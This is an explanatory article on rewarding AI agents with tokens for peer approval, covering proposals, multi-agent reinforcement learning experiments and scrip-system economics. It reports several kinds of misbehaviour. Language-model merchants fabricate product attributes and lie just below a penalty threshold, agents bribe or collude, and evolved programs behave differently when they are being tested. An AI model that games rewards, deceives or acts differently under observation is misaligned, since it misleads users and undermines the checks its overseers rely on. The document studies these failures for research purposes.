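# Rewarding Autonomous Agents with Tokens for Behaviour Their Peers Approve

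## What a peer-approval token scheme is

A peer-approval token scheme uses payments to steer autonomous AI agents. Agents in a network judge one another's actions, and those whose actions win approval receive tokens, such as computing credits or units of a cryptocurrency. No central supervisor has to define good behaviour in advance. Proponents hope that agents will come to act in ways that earn approval, and that their peers will approve of the behaviour people would want. Versions of the idea have circulated since at least 2023, mostly in forum posts and conceptual papers, though some of the mechanisms are older.

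An *agent* is a software system that chooses its own actions. Many current agents run on a language model; others are trained directly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that is followed by a numerical reward. A *token* in a peer-approval scheme is a countable unit that an agent can earn and use. In AI, the word also means a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. The two meanings can be confused because one obvious use for earned tokens is to exchange them for the right to process more text.

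An *approval* is one member's recorded positive judgement of another member's action. The member who judges is the *approver*, and in most designs every member is both an approver and a recipient. A formula called the *aggregation rule* turns approvals into a score for each agent, called its *credit*, and the scheme computes the agent's tokens from that score. The simplest aggregation rule counts the approvals each agent has received.

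These parts form a loop that repeats each round. An agent acts, and its peers look at the action, or whatever trace of it they can see, and approve or don't. The rule computes credit, and the scheme issues tokens. The agent's later behaviour then changes, either because training reinforces whatever preceded the tokens or because the agent plans ahead and values what tokens buy.

### Ten agents and a hundred tokens

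Take a network of ten agents. In each round every agent does one job, which it can do well or badly. Good work costs effort worth 4 tokens; bad work costs nothing. Each agent then looks at the other nine jobs and approves or does not approve each one. Judging is free, and nobody votes on their own job. The scheme issues 100 tokens a round and splits them in proportion to approvals received, so an agent $i$ with $a_i$ approvals earns

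$$t_i = 100 \times \frac{a_i}{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_{10}}$$

If nobody approves of anything, the scheme pays nothing that round.

Suppose all ten agents work well and approve honestly, meaning that each approves exactly the jobs it believes to be good. Every agent collects 9 of the 90 approvals, earns 10 tokens and nets 6 after effort. If one agent slacks, its honest peers give it no approvals, so it earns nothing and nets 0, while the other nine share the pool and earn 11.1 each. An agent does better by working well than by slacking however many others slack, because alongside $k$ other good workers it earns $100/(k+1)$ tokens, which is never less than 10.

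A rule is *incentive-compatible* if honest conduct is each participant's best choice, given what the others do. In the example, good work is an agent's best choice when approvers are honest, but honest approving is not, because the pool is fixed and every approval an agent gives to a rival reduces its own share. If one agent withholds all nine of its approvals in the round where everybody works well, it keeps the 9 it received, the others drop to 8 each, and the total falls to 81. It then earns 100 × 9/81 = 11.1 tokens instead of 10.

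Because an agent's best choice is defined "given what the others do", a rule can make honesty the best reply to honest peers and also make lying the best reply to liars. Even if a rule is incentive-compatible in this sense, agents may not end up at the honest outcome.

### Three links that can break

The scheme can produce good behaviour only if tokens influence what the agent does, peers approve honestly, and their honest approval matches what people want.

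Tokens change an agent's behaviour only if a training process uses them as reward or the agent acts to get what they buy. A language model with fixed weights and no information about its balance will go on doing what it did before. In the example, the net 6 tokens would be worth nothing to such an agent, so it would spend effort on working well and get back nothing it can use.

Agents can dishonestly withhold approval, as above, but dishonestly giving it is at least as damaging. If all ten agents come to approve everything, an agent that slacks keeps all 10 tokens it earns, while one that works keeps only 6. Agents then stop doing good work, even though the records still show all 90 possible approvals.

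Peers can also approve sincerely and still be wrong. Conduct is *aligned* when it serves what the people affected by the agents want, and peers can approve of conduct that doesn't. Their approval can be compared with *ground truth*, which is whether an action really was good, as a reliable outside check would find. Suppose work that merely looks good takes effort worth 1 token. If peers judge it in good faith by appearances and approve it, the agent nets 9 tokens. Peers may also see exactly what happened and like it for their own reasons. For example, ten agents could sincerely approve of a shortcut that saves all of them effort but leaves users worse off.

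Fixing one of these links does little to fix the others. For example, a rule that made every member approve honestly would still give the convincing fake 10 tokens.

### Where the idea comes from

The comparison behind these schemes dates from 2016, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argued that AI safety researchers and cryptoeconomists faced the same problem. Cryptoeconomics is the design of protocols that use payments and penalties to get self-interested strangers to follow the rules. Buterin observed that in both fields a crude, rigid mechanism has to govern something much cleverer than itself. He also compared their failures. An AI told to cure cancer might satisfy the wording by killing everyone, and The DAO, an investment fund run by code on Ethereum, had just suffered because one function allowed something its developers hadn't intended.

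The remedies Buterin thought the fields could share were mostly restraints: forced delays before an action takes effect, curators with limited powers, and mathematical proofs that a program cannot do certain things. He did not propose paying AI agents for each other's approval. His analogy also does not extend to judging behaviour, because a blockchain can itself check whether a transaction follows the rules but cannot check whether an agent behaved well. A peer-approval scheme is meant to supply that check through peer judgement.

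An early proposal that resembles the full loop appeared in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with much informal discussion of AI safety. *Half-baked alignment idea*, a post by the pseudonymous user ozb, suggests using reinforcement learning to train agents in a world of many agents with very different levels of intelligence, where each must "eat" a resource that takes cooperation to secure. When a commenter asked what would count as cooperation, ozb replied that to survive or earn reward, an agent would have to consume a virtual resource that only the efforts of many agents can provide. The simple version would use votes, and a more complicated one would use tokens that each agent receives at a fixed rate. Agents could not steal tokens or food, and there would be plenty for everyone who could get others to cooperate. ozb expected a form of tit-for-tat to emerge, in which agents detect and deter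 liars. The trained part would then act as a "conscience" that sets goals for a separate and possibly smarter language model.

ozb's proposal deliberately has no objective test of whether an individual agent cooperates, apart from whether it can get other agents to cooperate with it. Approval therefore defines good conduct inside the simulation, and the proposal relies on the hope that this definition still works outside it. Commenters replied that an agent could create many other agents to vote for it, which ozb called a legitimate point, and that agents would keep getting better at deceiving each other. ozb also volunteered the concern that agents that learn to treat each other well might not treat humans well.

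Another forum proposal from 2023 applied consensus mechanisms to alignment differently. People would set targets with end dates, then predict which policies would meet them and whether people in the future would approve of the results. An AI would train continually on those predictions. The author reasoned that deception would never be entirely safe because the rounds of approval would never stop. The approvers in this design are humans, so agents do not judge one another. The author had a low opinion of the proposal as it stood.

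From late 2024, the idea began to appear in papers that used cryptocurrency terms. *Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) describes a token framework for both humans and agents. Its third author is an AI trading agent. An agent might earn tokens for accurate data, efficient operation or creative output, and people would earn them for supplying data or useful feedback. The paper discusses incentive-compatible contracts but gives no payment rule of its own, and it says that only study in real settings can show whether the framework has any value.

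In *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, Chaffer (2025) proposes AgentBound Tokens, which stay permanently with one agent. The agent must deposit them as security before taking on risky tasks. Its influence over the network would depend partly on that deposit and partly on "network-judged contributions". This comes close to peer approval, but contributions are also measured by things like task success rates and energy efficiency, which peers need not judge. Chaffer names many other components, including confiscation for misconduct, decay for inactive agents and caps on concentration, but gives no formulas for them and presents several as "what if" questions. Chaffer describes the paper as purely theoretical.

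*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at Google DeepMind, is a broader survey of the choices open to anyone who designs markets for agents, including special currencies, reputation records and links between currency and computing power. Its discussion of credit shows how the ten-agent example is simplified by treating every job as independent. A user may see an answer from one agent that relied on a second, which relied on a third. Tomašev and colleagues want credit to pass back along that chain according to how useful each contribution was. They also warn that advanced agents may deceive to collect rewards without doing what the rewards were for. They recommend small supervised pilots but do not settle on a payment rule.

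The sketch closest to a pure peer-approval scheme is *AI Systems Have No Hunger* (2026), a post on the forum of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent holds a balance of "I-Coins" and spends them to answer users. To get more, it needs other agents to read its outputs and pay for them out of their own reserves, and an agent whose balance reaches zero faces permanent deletion. Approval is free in the ten-agent example, but here the approver pays for it and so needs a reason to approve. The reason the post gives is that evaluating others makes an agent more visible, and so more likely to receive paid evaluations itself. That might be enough, or it might encourage agents to trade favours. The author, a self-described outsider, thought random and anonymous pools of evaluators would make collusion impossible. A commenter disputed this and predicted that agents whose survival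 depends on a score will optimise the score. The author agreed that this was the hard problem.

Two papers from early 2026 describe the payments in slightly more detail. *The Agent Economy* (2026) lists token rewards in proportion to the value created, measured by client satisfaction or later impact, and deposits that agents lose when their work fails. *Bit-politeia* (2026) sets out a procedure for a community of AI agents. One member proposes a reward for another's research contribution, the rest of its group assess the contribution and suggest amounts, and a top-level group confirms the final figure. The procedure fixes who decides and in what order, but the amount remains a matter of judgement, and the paper cautions that generous rewards would inflate the currency.

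### Mechanisms with the arithmetic filled in

Designs with full payment rules do exist. They come largely from other fields, though, and mostly pay for something narrower than aligned behaviour.

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, studied communities such as Wikipedia, where members have to spot contributions that break shared standards and may honestly disagree about borderline cases. A random committee of monitors judges each submission, and each monitor's payment depends on their own verdict and the majority's. The paper proves that honest checking is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone, but acknowledges others, including one in which every monitor always reports "acceptable". Unlike in the ten-agent example, tokens go to the monitors, who need them to post submissions of their own. A good submission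 earns its author no reward beyond getting posted, so the mechanism encourages honest verdicts but relies on the value members place on posting to reward good work.

*BitTensor* (Rao, Steeves and colleagues, 2020) proposes paying for the work itself, through a market in which machine-learning systems rank one another and high-ranking peers receive additional weight in the network. The paper acknowledges that peer ranking alone does not resist collusion, and it adds a term that favours peers with wide trust. The network that grew out of this proposal is now in operation. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), each new block of its ledger creates tokens, with 41% going to the "miners" who run AI models, 41% to the "validators" who score their output, and 18% to whoever set up that particular market. The network turns judgements into tokens by formula, but it separates workers from judges.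 The judges also score the quality of a service, so a miner could rank highly at a task that harms people.

Reinforcement learning has its own version, which researchers call peer incentivisation. *MEDIATE*, a 2025 paper on the subject, describes it as agents shaping each other's behaviour by exchanging reward tokens on top of the reward their environment supplies. Such a token is a number in the training signal. Training acts on it directly, so it does not need to buy anything, and the designer gets a much firmer link between token and behaviour than with tokens held in a wallet.

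The specified design that aims most directly at alignment comes from *Alignment as Equilibrium Design*, a 2026 post about a research paper, and uses no tokens. One model attempts a task and another audits the result with some probability. If the auditor raises a flag, the two go through a more resource-intensive resolution process. Its outcome determines penalties, which are applied through further training. An optimiser adjusts the size of the incentives as the game proceeds. In experiments with coding agents, the best adaptive version reduced incorrect, made-up solutions by about 32% compared with the strongest main baseline. The post calls the evaluation preliminary, but the result is some evidence that well-chosen incentives between models can change their behaviour, at least when training enforces them. The setup assumes that the models do not collude and, initially, that the resolution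 process reaches the correct verdict. A network that relies on peer approval alone cannot take either assumption for granted.

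## Making tokens change what an agent does

Tokens can change a network's behaviour in three ways. A training process can count them as reward and adjust an agent's weights. A running agent can see how many tokens it has earned and change its plans. Agents can also be required to pay for computing with tokens, so that those that earn too few stop operating and the others continue.

These channels have different requirements. Training can work even if the agent has no information about tokens, provided that tokens count towards the quantity the learning algorithm maximises, the agent sometimes tries the good action, and the tokens outweigh any reward for bad conduct. An agent running with fixed weights must receive information about its earnings, have goals that spending tokens would advance, and be able to identify which of its actions affected those earnings. Rewarding agents with computing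 resources can change a network even if no agent learns anything, as long as agents differ in their conduct, those differences persist from round to round, and the tokens they earn reflect them.

### Tokens as a training reward

Suppose a training process subtracts 4 from an agent's reward for the effort of good work and adds $w$ for each token the agent earns. If the other nine agents work well, good work scores $10w - 4$ and slacking scores 0, so training favours good work only when $w$ is above 0.4. Setting $w$ to 0.3 would train agents to slack, even if every approval was honest.

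Research on peer incentivisation has faced this problem of scale. The research is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at once in a shared world, each from its own reward. Researchers usually test peer incentivisation in social dilemmas, games where each player gains by being selfish but everyone loses if all of them are selfish.

In 2020 Lupu and Precup introduced *gifting*, which gives an agent an extra action that hands a reward to another agent. The giver either loses what it gives or, in another version, draws on a budget that the environment's rewards can refill. The same year Yang, Li and colleagues proposed LIO (Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents), in which each agent trains a second network that takes all the other agents' actions as input and sets a reward for each of them. An agent that receives a gift or a LIO reward cannot send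 a response, and neither method lets agents penalise each other.

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, added a way to answer. Their method, MATE, relies on each agent's *value function*, a learned estimate $\hat V$ of the reward it will collect from its present position onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. After each step, the agent checks whether things went at least as well as it had estimated:

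$$\text{MI}(r) = r + \gamma \hat V(\text{new position}) - \hat V(\text{old position})$$

A result of zero or more counts as an improvement. The exchange of tokens then has three steps:

1. An agent whose own reward passes the check sends a token of fixed size $x$ to each neighbour.
2. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and runs the same check. It replies with $+x$ if the total passes and $-x$ if it doesn't.
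3. Each agent trains on its environmental reward plus the largest token it received in step 1 and the smallest reply it received in step 2.

Because the last step uses the smallest reply, a single rejection costs the sender a full token, however many neighbours accepted.

In Coin, one of the test games, agents of different colours move around a grid collecting coins. Any coin earns its collector 1, but if the coin has another agent's colour, that agent loses 2. Suppose the token is worth 1 and the value estimates cancel out, so that only immediate rewards count. If agent A takes B's coin and sends B a token, B is still down by 1, so it replies with −1, and A's reward falls from 1 to 0. If A takes a coin of its own colour, B loses nothing, so it replies to A's token with +1 and also sends A a token, and A trains on 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

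Phan and colleagues compared MATE with LIO, both forms of gifting, random play, and *naive* learners that exchange nothing. They ran each method 20 times in three games. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, MATE and LIO learned to cooperate, while gifting and naive learners ended in mutual betrayal. MATE did best in Coin with both two and four agents. LIO came second, but the results with two agents suggest that one LIO agent collected most of the coins and rewarded the other for staying away.

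In the third game, Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain, and never grow back once agents have picked them all. Agents can also disable each other for 25 steps. Gifting, LIO and naive learning harvested about as much as MATE with six agents. With twelve, MATE kept its harvest steady, while the other three methods improved and then declined as agents disabled each other to reach the apples. A simpler form of MATE, which compared each reward with the agent's past average, did worse than naive learning in Harvest and failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. MATE therefore seems to depend on agents having a reasonable estimate of their long-term reward.

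It also depends heavily on the size of the token. In Coin with four agents, Phan and colleagues tried five sizes from 0.25 to 4, and only a token of 1 earned the group more than random play. The arithmetic above may explain this. At 0.25, A keeps 0.75 of the reward for its theft. At 2, the token covers B's whole loss, so B accepts and A's reward for the theft rises to 3. They call this bribery, and in their runs a single agent often rewarded all the others for moving away. Tokens worth 4 failed differently in Harvest, because neighbours could earn more by rewarding each other for doing nothing than by picking apples.

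The sender of a MATE token does not lose it, unlike the sender of a token from a wallet. Ten agents with MATE tokens worth 1 could add as much as 20 to the network's total reward at every step, whereas the ten-agent scheme has a fixed pool of 100. The protocol also computes approval automatically from an agent's own reward. Approval therefore means only that the agent is doing at least as well as it expected, and no agent can approve dishonestly.

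Agents can still break the protocol in other ways. Phan and colleagues tested what happens when one agent does so, for example by leaving rejections out of its training reward. This made no difference in Harvest with twelve agents, where agents communicate only with those nearby. In Coin with four agents, where all agents communicate with one another, cooperation fell but stayed above the level of naive learners. A real network could have many such agents, since whoever trains an agent decides what goes into its reward.

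*MEDIATE* extends MATE so that the designer no longer has to guess the token size. Its experiments with fixed tokens showed that guessing is hard because the right size depends on the rewards and the number of agents. A token of 1 worked in the ordinary Coin game but failed when the rewards were scaled down, and with six agents about 1.5 worked best. Two agents also cooperated most when both sent tokens of the same size, either 1 or 2, and less when one sent 1 and the other 2.

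In *MEDIATE* each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and revises it after every ten episodes of play. It averages its value estimates over each episode, takes the median $M$ of the ten averages, and compares this with the previous median:

$$\text{change in token} = 0.1 \times \frac{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}}{M_{\text{old}}} \times |r_{\min}|$$

Here $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward the agent has received from its environment. If the median rises from 10 to 12 and the lowest reward was −2, the token grows by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04. A token cannot fall below zero. When the value estimates are negative, the token grows as the agent's prospects get worse.

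The agents then agree on a common token size without revealing their own. Each splits its token into pieces that add up to the whole, keeps one piece, and sends one to each neighbour. Every agent announces the sum of the pieces it now holds. These sums add up to the total of all the tokens, so dividing by the number of agents gives the average. In the *synchronised* version each agent starts its next revision from that average, and in the *isolated* version it starts from its own previous size.

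The table gives final results averaged over eight runs. The Coin results are the share of coins collected by the agent of the matching colour, and the Harvest results are the group's total reward.

| Method | Harvest, 6 agents | Coin, 6 agents | Coin, 2 agents, scaled-down rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MEDIATE*, synchronised | 1212 ± 20 | 0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.93 ± 0.08 |
| *MEDIATE*, isolated | 1232 ± 17 | 0.41 ± 0.16 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
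| Same token formula, no consensus | 1204 ± 35 | 0.18 ± 0.09 | 0.86 ± 0.08 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 1177 ± 20 | 0.39 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.01 |
| LIO | 1192 ± 20 | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |
| Gifting from a budget | 1232 ± 23 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.03 |
| Gifting at the giver's expense | 1230 ± 20 | 0.16 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 |
| Naive learning | 1220 ± 25 | 0.16 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 |

The clearest gain is in the two-agent game. With six agents, picking up coins at random would give a share of about 0.17, so LIO, gifting and naive learning did no better than chance. The synchronised version reached 0.50, but its range overlaps with MATE's. Consensus made a large difference, since the same token formula reached only 0.18 without it. In Harvest, agents with no tokens did about as well as any other group, which fits the earlier finding that six agents are too few to make that game difficult.

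None of these tests included an agent that cheats, and the consensus step looks vulnerable to one. If nine agents have tokens of 1 and the tenth claims 11, the average becomes 2, which was large enough for bribery in four-agent Coin. Splitting the values into pieces, which protects privacy, would also hide which agent cheated.

*PIMAEX* (2025) later applied peer incentives to exploration, drawing on earlier research that rewards agents for influencing what others do. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) addresses rewards that change over time, which Phan and colleagues had named as a difficulty for any fixed token.

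These experiments show that peer tokens can change behaviour through training, at least in small games. The learners in the MATE experiments were tiny neural networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and each run lasted 50,000 episodes. A language-model agent already working in a network of agents often has fixed weights, in which case tokens can influence it only through what it reads.

### Tokens as a consequence the agent reads about

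Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested whether language-model agents respond to such a consequence. The agents were merchants in a simulated online market built from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each merchant saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Instead of tokens, the market used a star rating that played a similar role. The rating fell when buyers complained, and a merchant with a lower rating sold less.

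The researchers measured *fabrication*, the share of the attributes a merchant added that its product did not have. Under competitive pressure, a standard honesty instruction did little, and four models still fabricated 63% to 80% of the attributes they added. Of six phrasings, only a warning that fabrication would bring complaints and a penalty helped much, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose rates were still 48% and 43%. Gemma-3-27B stayed at 81% and Llama-3.3-70B at 72%. All four were well behind the strongest models when the paper appeared, so the exact rates may not hold for those.

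The simulated platform cannot check claims against the truth. It sees only a complaint rate $D$:

$$D = p_{\text{det}}(r)\,H + p_{\text{false}}\,(1 - H) + \varepsilon$$

$H$ is the hidden harm, which grows with fabrication and with the merchant's reputation $r$, because a trusted merchant reaches more buyers. A misled buyer complains with probability $p_{\text{det}}$, a satisfied one complains by mistake with probability $p_{\text{false}}$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Reputation runs from 0 to 1. It recovers a little each round and then loses a penalty, which the researchers call CARP:

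$$P = c\,(1 + \lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D - \tau)$$

The constant $c$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to complaint rates above the threshold $\tau$, because even an honest merchant receives some complaints. The platform can estimate $\tau$ from the merchants with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group. The term $1 + \lambda r$ makes the penalty harsher for merchants with high ratings, because buyers scrutinise them less and the same lie draws fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues used $\tau \approx 0.075$ and $\lambda \approx 3.6$. With $c$ set to 1 for illustration, a complaint rate of 0.05 brings no penalty. A rate of 0.275 brings a penalty of 0.2 at the bottom of the reputation scale and 0.92 at the top. The designer has to assume a value for $\lambda$, because the platform never finds out which buyers were misled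 and so can't learn the right value from complaints alone.

CARP gave the best consumer welfare of any penalty tested on all four models. This measure counts both misled buyers and sales that honest merchants lost to mistaken complaints. Honest merchants kept 100% of their sales under CARP, 96% under three established reputation rules, and 91% under a strong flat penalty. Under CARP without the threshold $\tau$, they kept only 89%.

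Those comparisons all used merchants that also received a written prompt, called SPARC, whenever their score fell. To find out whether the penalty or the prompt changed their behaviour, Yang and colleagues ran four groups:

- no penalty and no note
- no penalty and a placebo note about organisation and wording
- the CARP penalty and the same placebo note
- the CARP penalty and the SPARC note

The placebo arrived in the same rounds as SPARC. By itself, it changed the fabrication share by between −0.04 and +0.02, and adding the penalty made almost no difference. Compared with the placebo alone, the penalty with SPARC cut the share by 0.57 and 0.62 for the two models that fabricated most, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the other two. These figures come from a version that kept the lesson in the merchant's context for the rest of the run. Without that memory, merchants started fabricating again whenever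 their reputation recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret the change as self-interest, because merchants lied freely when lying carried no penalty. The wording of SPARC makes this interpretation uncertain. It doesn't mention honesty, but it includes a warning to the merchant that its last change is hurting it and the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." A merchant could become more honest just by obeying. No group received that instruction without a penalty, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the instruction. Under the penalty, the merchants' written reasoning referred to correcting their own mistakes in 62% to 80% of rounds, but much of that explanation came from SPARC.

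In either case, the merchants could see their rating fall, and most did not act on it. Fabrication stayed near 0.5 even when the prompt included a warning every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Under SPARC, it was 0.06 to 0.31. A peer-approval scheme for agents like these would probably have to tell an agent which action lost it approval, since a smaller balance alone might have no effect.

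Language-model buyers usually preferred a listing padded with invented features to the honest version. Gemma did so 80% of the time after a single invention, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini at least 95% of the time, and Llama nearly always. The buyers could not check the claims, so the result does not show that they would knowingly accept a lie. But approval given at the moment of choice would reward fabrication, and the penalty relies on complaints that arrive later.

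Yang and colleagues also told merchants about the forgiven complaints and instructed them to lie just enough to stay under the threshold. The merchants misjudged how much they could lie, fabricated at rates of 0.47 to 0.77, and lost their reputations. Under CARP they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. The researchers estimate that a merchant that calculated perfectly would stay below the threshold and do much less harm, about 2.3%, rising to 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common. The protection fails once complaints from misled buyers are hardly more frequent than mistaken ones. The researchers did not test colluding merchants or buyers that learn.

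In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got running agents to respond without ordering them to correct their behaviour. Their system, ALIGN, has language-model agents post public judgements of one another in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. In its simplest test, a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff so that its partner gains 5, and the recipient then posts a public message about the donor. No two agents meet twice, and each agent alternates between the two roles. Agents receive no tokens for good conduct, but a donor's record can affect whether others help it later.

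In theory, that record should matter if agents value the next round enough. Suppose a donor gives up $c$ to provide a benefit of $b$, and agents help only those with a clean record. Donating now keeps the donor eligible for a benefit of $b$ in the next round, which it values at $\gamma b$. Donating is therefore worthwhile if $\gamma \geq c/b$, which is 0.2 in this test. If the ten-agent scheme paid its 10 tokens one round late, the same reasoning would require $\gamma$ to be at least 4/10. However, universal refusal is also an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the game has a known last round. Nobody has a reason to donate in that round, so nobody has a reason to donate in the one before, and so on back to the start.

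Zhu and colleagues tested four models they class as reasoning models and four chat models in a game with no fixed end. Without gossip, the reasoning models never donated, and the chat models donated between 0% and 36% of the time. With gossip, the reasoning models donated 69% to 100% of the time and the chat models 60% to 99%. The reasoning models followed the incentives more closely. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode always donated at $\gamma = 0.99$, donated 80% of the time at 0.5, and never donated at 0.1, which is below the theoretical limit. GPT-4o Mini, a chat model, donated at least 99% of the time at all three values. When the game had a known end, reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, while some chat models kept donating.

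This suggests that reasoning models in a token scheme may more reliably respond to good incentives and exploit bad ones. A scheme that announced its final payout would let them make the backward calculation described above. Zhu and colleagues also gave the agents a motive, by instructing each one to be self-interested and far-sighted and telling it that public messages could affect how others treated it. An agent without such instructions might not act to protect its record. The main tests were also short, with four donation decisions per agent.

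Open-ended messages worked better than a simple mark of approval. When Zhu and colleagues replaced gossip with a signal of 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told that 1 meant good, and even then several models did worse than with full messages. The ten-agent scheme also uses a 1-or-0 signal. About three-quarters of chat models' messages about agents that refused to donate were neutral, whereas reasoning models criticised those agents in about three-quarters of their messages.

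### Tokens as a resource for staying in operation

Tokens can shift activity from bad agents to good ones even if no agent changes its behaviour. In the simulated market, a merchant that kept lying lost reputation and reached fewer buyers. In ALIGN, as reports accumulated about a newcomer that never donated, agents gave it less help. Requiring agents to pay for computing with tokens would strengthen this effect. Agents that ran out of tokens would stop, as in the I-Coin proposal, and agents with a surplus could run for longer or run more copies.

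Programs have competed for computing resources in artificial-life experiments for decades. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short self-copying programs competed for processor time and memory. Some evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for performing logical operations, and some lineages evolved to perform quite complex ones. Rewarding a task with processor time can therefore lead programs to evolve the ability to do it.

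It can also produce programs that pass a check without having the property the check is meant to detect. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, measured mutants in a separate test environment so that he could remove any that copied themselves faster than their parents. Programs evolved that responded to the test environment by not copying themselves, but copied themselves quickly outside it. These programs were far simpler than language-model agents, and nobody had trained them to deceive.

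The ten-agent example shows how quickly the same thing could happen with approvals. Suppose effort uses up computing, and the network divides a fixed amount of computing each round in proportion to the tokens each agent has left after its costs. Nine agents do good work and keep 6 tokens each. One does work that merely looks good, gets the same approvals, and keeps 9. Its share grows by half relative to the others' every round, so after six rounds it and its copies hold about 56% of the computing, even though no agent has learned anything and every approver has been sincere.

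Selection would favour anything else that raises approvals or lowers costs. Agents would do well if they picked easy, visible jobs, spent their time soliciting approval or started with a large balance. Luck matters too when balances are small. A good worker that its peers misjudge twice in a row spends 8 tokens and earns none, which eliminates it if it had fewer than 8 in reserve. A slacker spends nothing and would never run out, so the network would also have to charge agents for running.

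An agent that can read its balance may change its behaviour as it nears zero. If it expects to stop operating after the next round, a good reputation can do little for it. The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments mostly stopped cooperating in games with a known end. The threat of removal could then influence the agents closest to removal least, unless they can realistically recover through good conduct.

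## Deciding what tokens buy and how many to issue

An agent values tokens for what they buy, so rewards stop affecting it once it holds more than it can soon use. In the ten-agent scheme, good work takes effort worth 4 tokens and earns 10. Suppose an agent spends 10 tokens on computing every round and values computing 10% less for each round it has to wait. With no savings, it can use its next 10 tokens at once. With 80 saved, it will spend those first, so the next 10 will sit unused for eight rounds and are worth only 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.3 tokens to it now. With 90 saved, they are worth 3.9, which is less than the effort. The agent then does better to slack until its savings run down, even if every approver is honest and the reward is unchanged.

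This problem also arises in *scrip systems*, closed economies that run on their own token. Friedman, Halpern and Kash modelled one in 2006, with file-sharing networks in mind, and their later work addresses how many tokens such a system should issue.

### When an agent chooses to work

*Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) analyses a model in which one random agent in each round wants a job done and has to pay 1 token for it. Some of the other agents are able to do the job, and each decides whether to volunteer. The system picks one volunteer at random to do the job and take the token. The requester gains utility, which can be set at 1, and the worker loses a smaller amount of utility, $\alpha$. Agents discount future utility by a factor $\gamma$ per unit of time. Tokens are useful only for buying jobs, and the price is fixed.

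An agent in this position can do almost as well as possible with a *threshold strategy*, which means volunteering only when it holds fewer than $k$ tokens. The best threshold is the largest $k$ for which

$$\alpha \le E\left[\gamma^{J(k)}\right]$$

where $J(k)$ is the time until an agent that starts with $k$ tokens runs out, and $E$ denotes the average over the luck of who asks and who gets the work. An extra token makes a difference only at the moment when the agent would otherwise be unable to pay. The more tokens it holds, the further off that moment is and the less the extra token is worth today.

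Agents have a higher threshold when they are more patient or lose less utility by working. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2007), gives an example with 1,000 agents and an average of 4 tokens each. Agents that lost 0.05 units of utility per job worked until they held 20 tokens, while those that lost 0.15 stopped at 13.

### Why more tokens help until work stops

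In a large network of similar agents that all use threshold $k$, the share of agents holding $i$ tokens settles close to

$$\frac{\lambda^i}{1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^k}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen to give the right average. The table applies this formula to a threshold of 4. It assumes that a requester who can pay always finds a worker, as long as some agents are below the threshold.

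| Average tokens per agent | Agents with no tokens | Agents at the threshold | Requests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 5% | 54% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 5% | 46% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Adding tokens helps at first because more agents can pay. When the average number of tokens per agent reaches the threshold, every agent has all the tokens it wants, so none of them works.

In practice the stoppage comes sooner, because agents lower their thresholds as tokens become more plentiful. More requesters can pay and fewer agents compete for the work, so an agent can keep a smaller reserve and still expect to earn quickly when it needs to. Its lower threshold reduces competition further, which leads other agents to lower theirs. Kash and colleagues prove that when the average amount of money is below a critical level, the network has an equilibrium in which agents work. Above that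 level, the only equilibrium in threshold strategies is one where nobody works, because there is no point in earning a token that nobody will accept. They call this a *monetary crash*, and issuing more tokens cannot reverse it.

*An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012), a companion paper, proves that a working equilibrium exists for any fixed amount of money if agents are patient enough. This is consistent with the crash result because the critical amount applies to agents with a given level of patience.

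The best supply is therefore just below the point of collapse. Kash and colleagues calculated one case with 10,000 agents, in which doing a job lowered an agent's utility by 0.08. Welfare rose as tokens were added, until the system crashed somewhere between 10.25 and 10.5 tokens per agent. But they advise designers to stay some way below the critical point, because a small error in estimating what agents want could stop all work.

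Something similar happened to the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, a group of parents in Washington who paid each other in coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. When coupons were scarce, couples stayed at home to save them, which left other couples with no way to earn any. The co-op issued more, and couples started going out again. It then issued so many that couples had plenty and no longer wanted to babysit.

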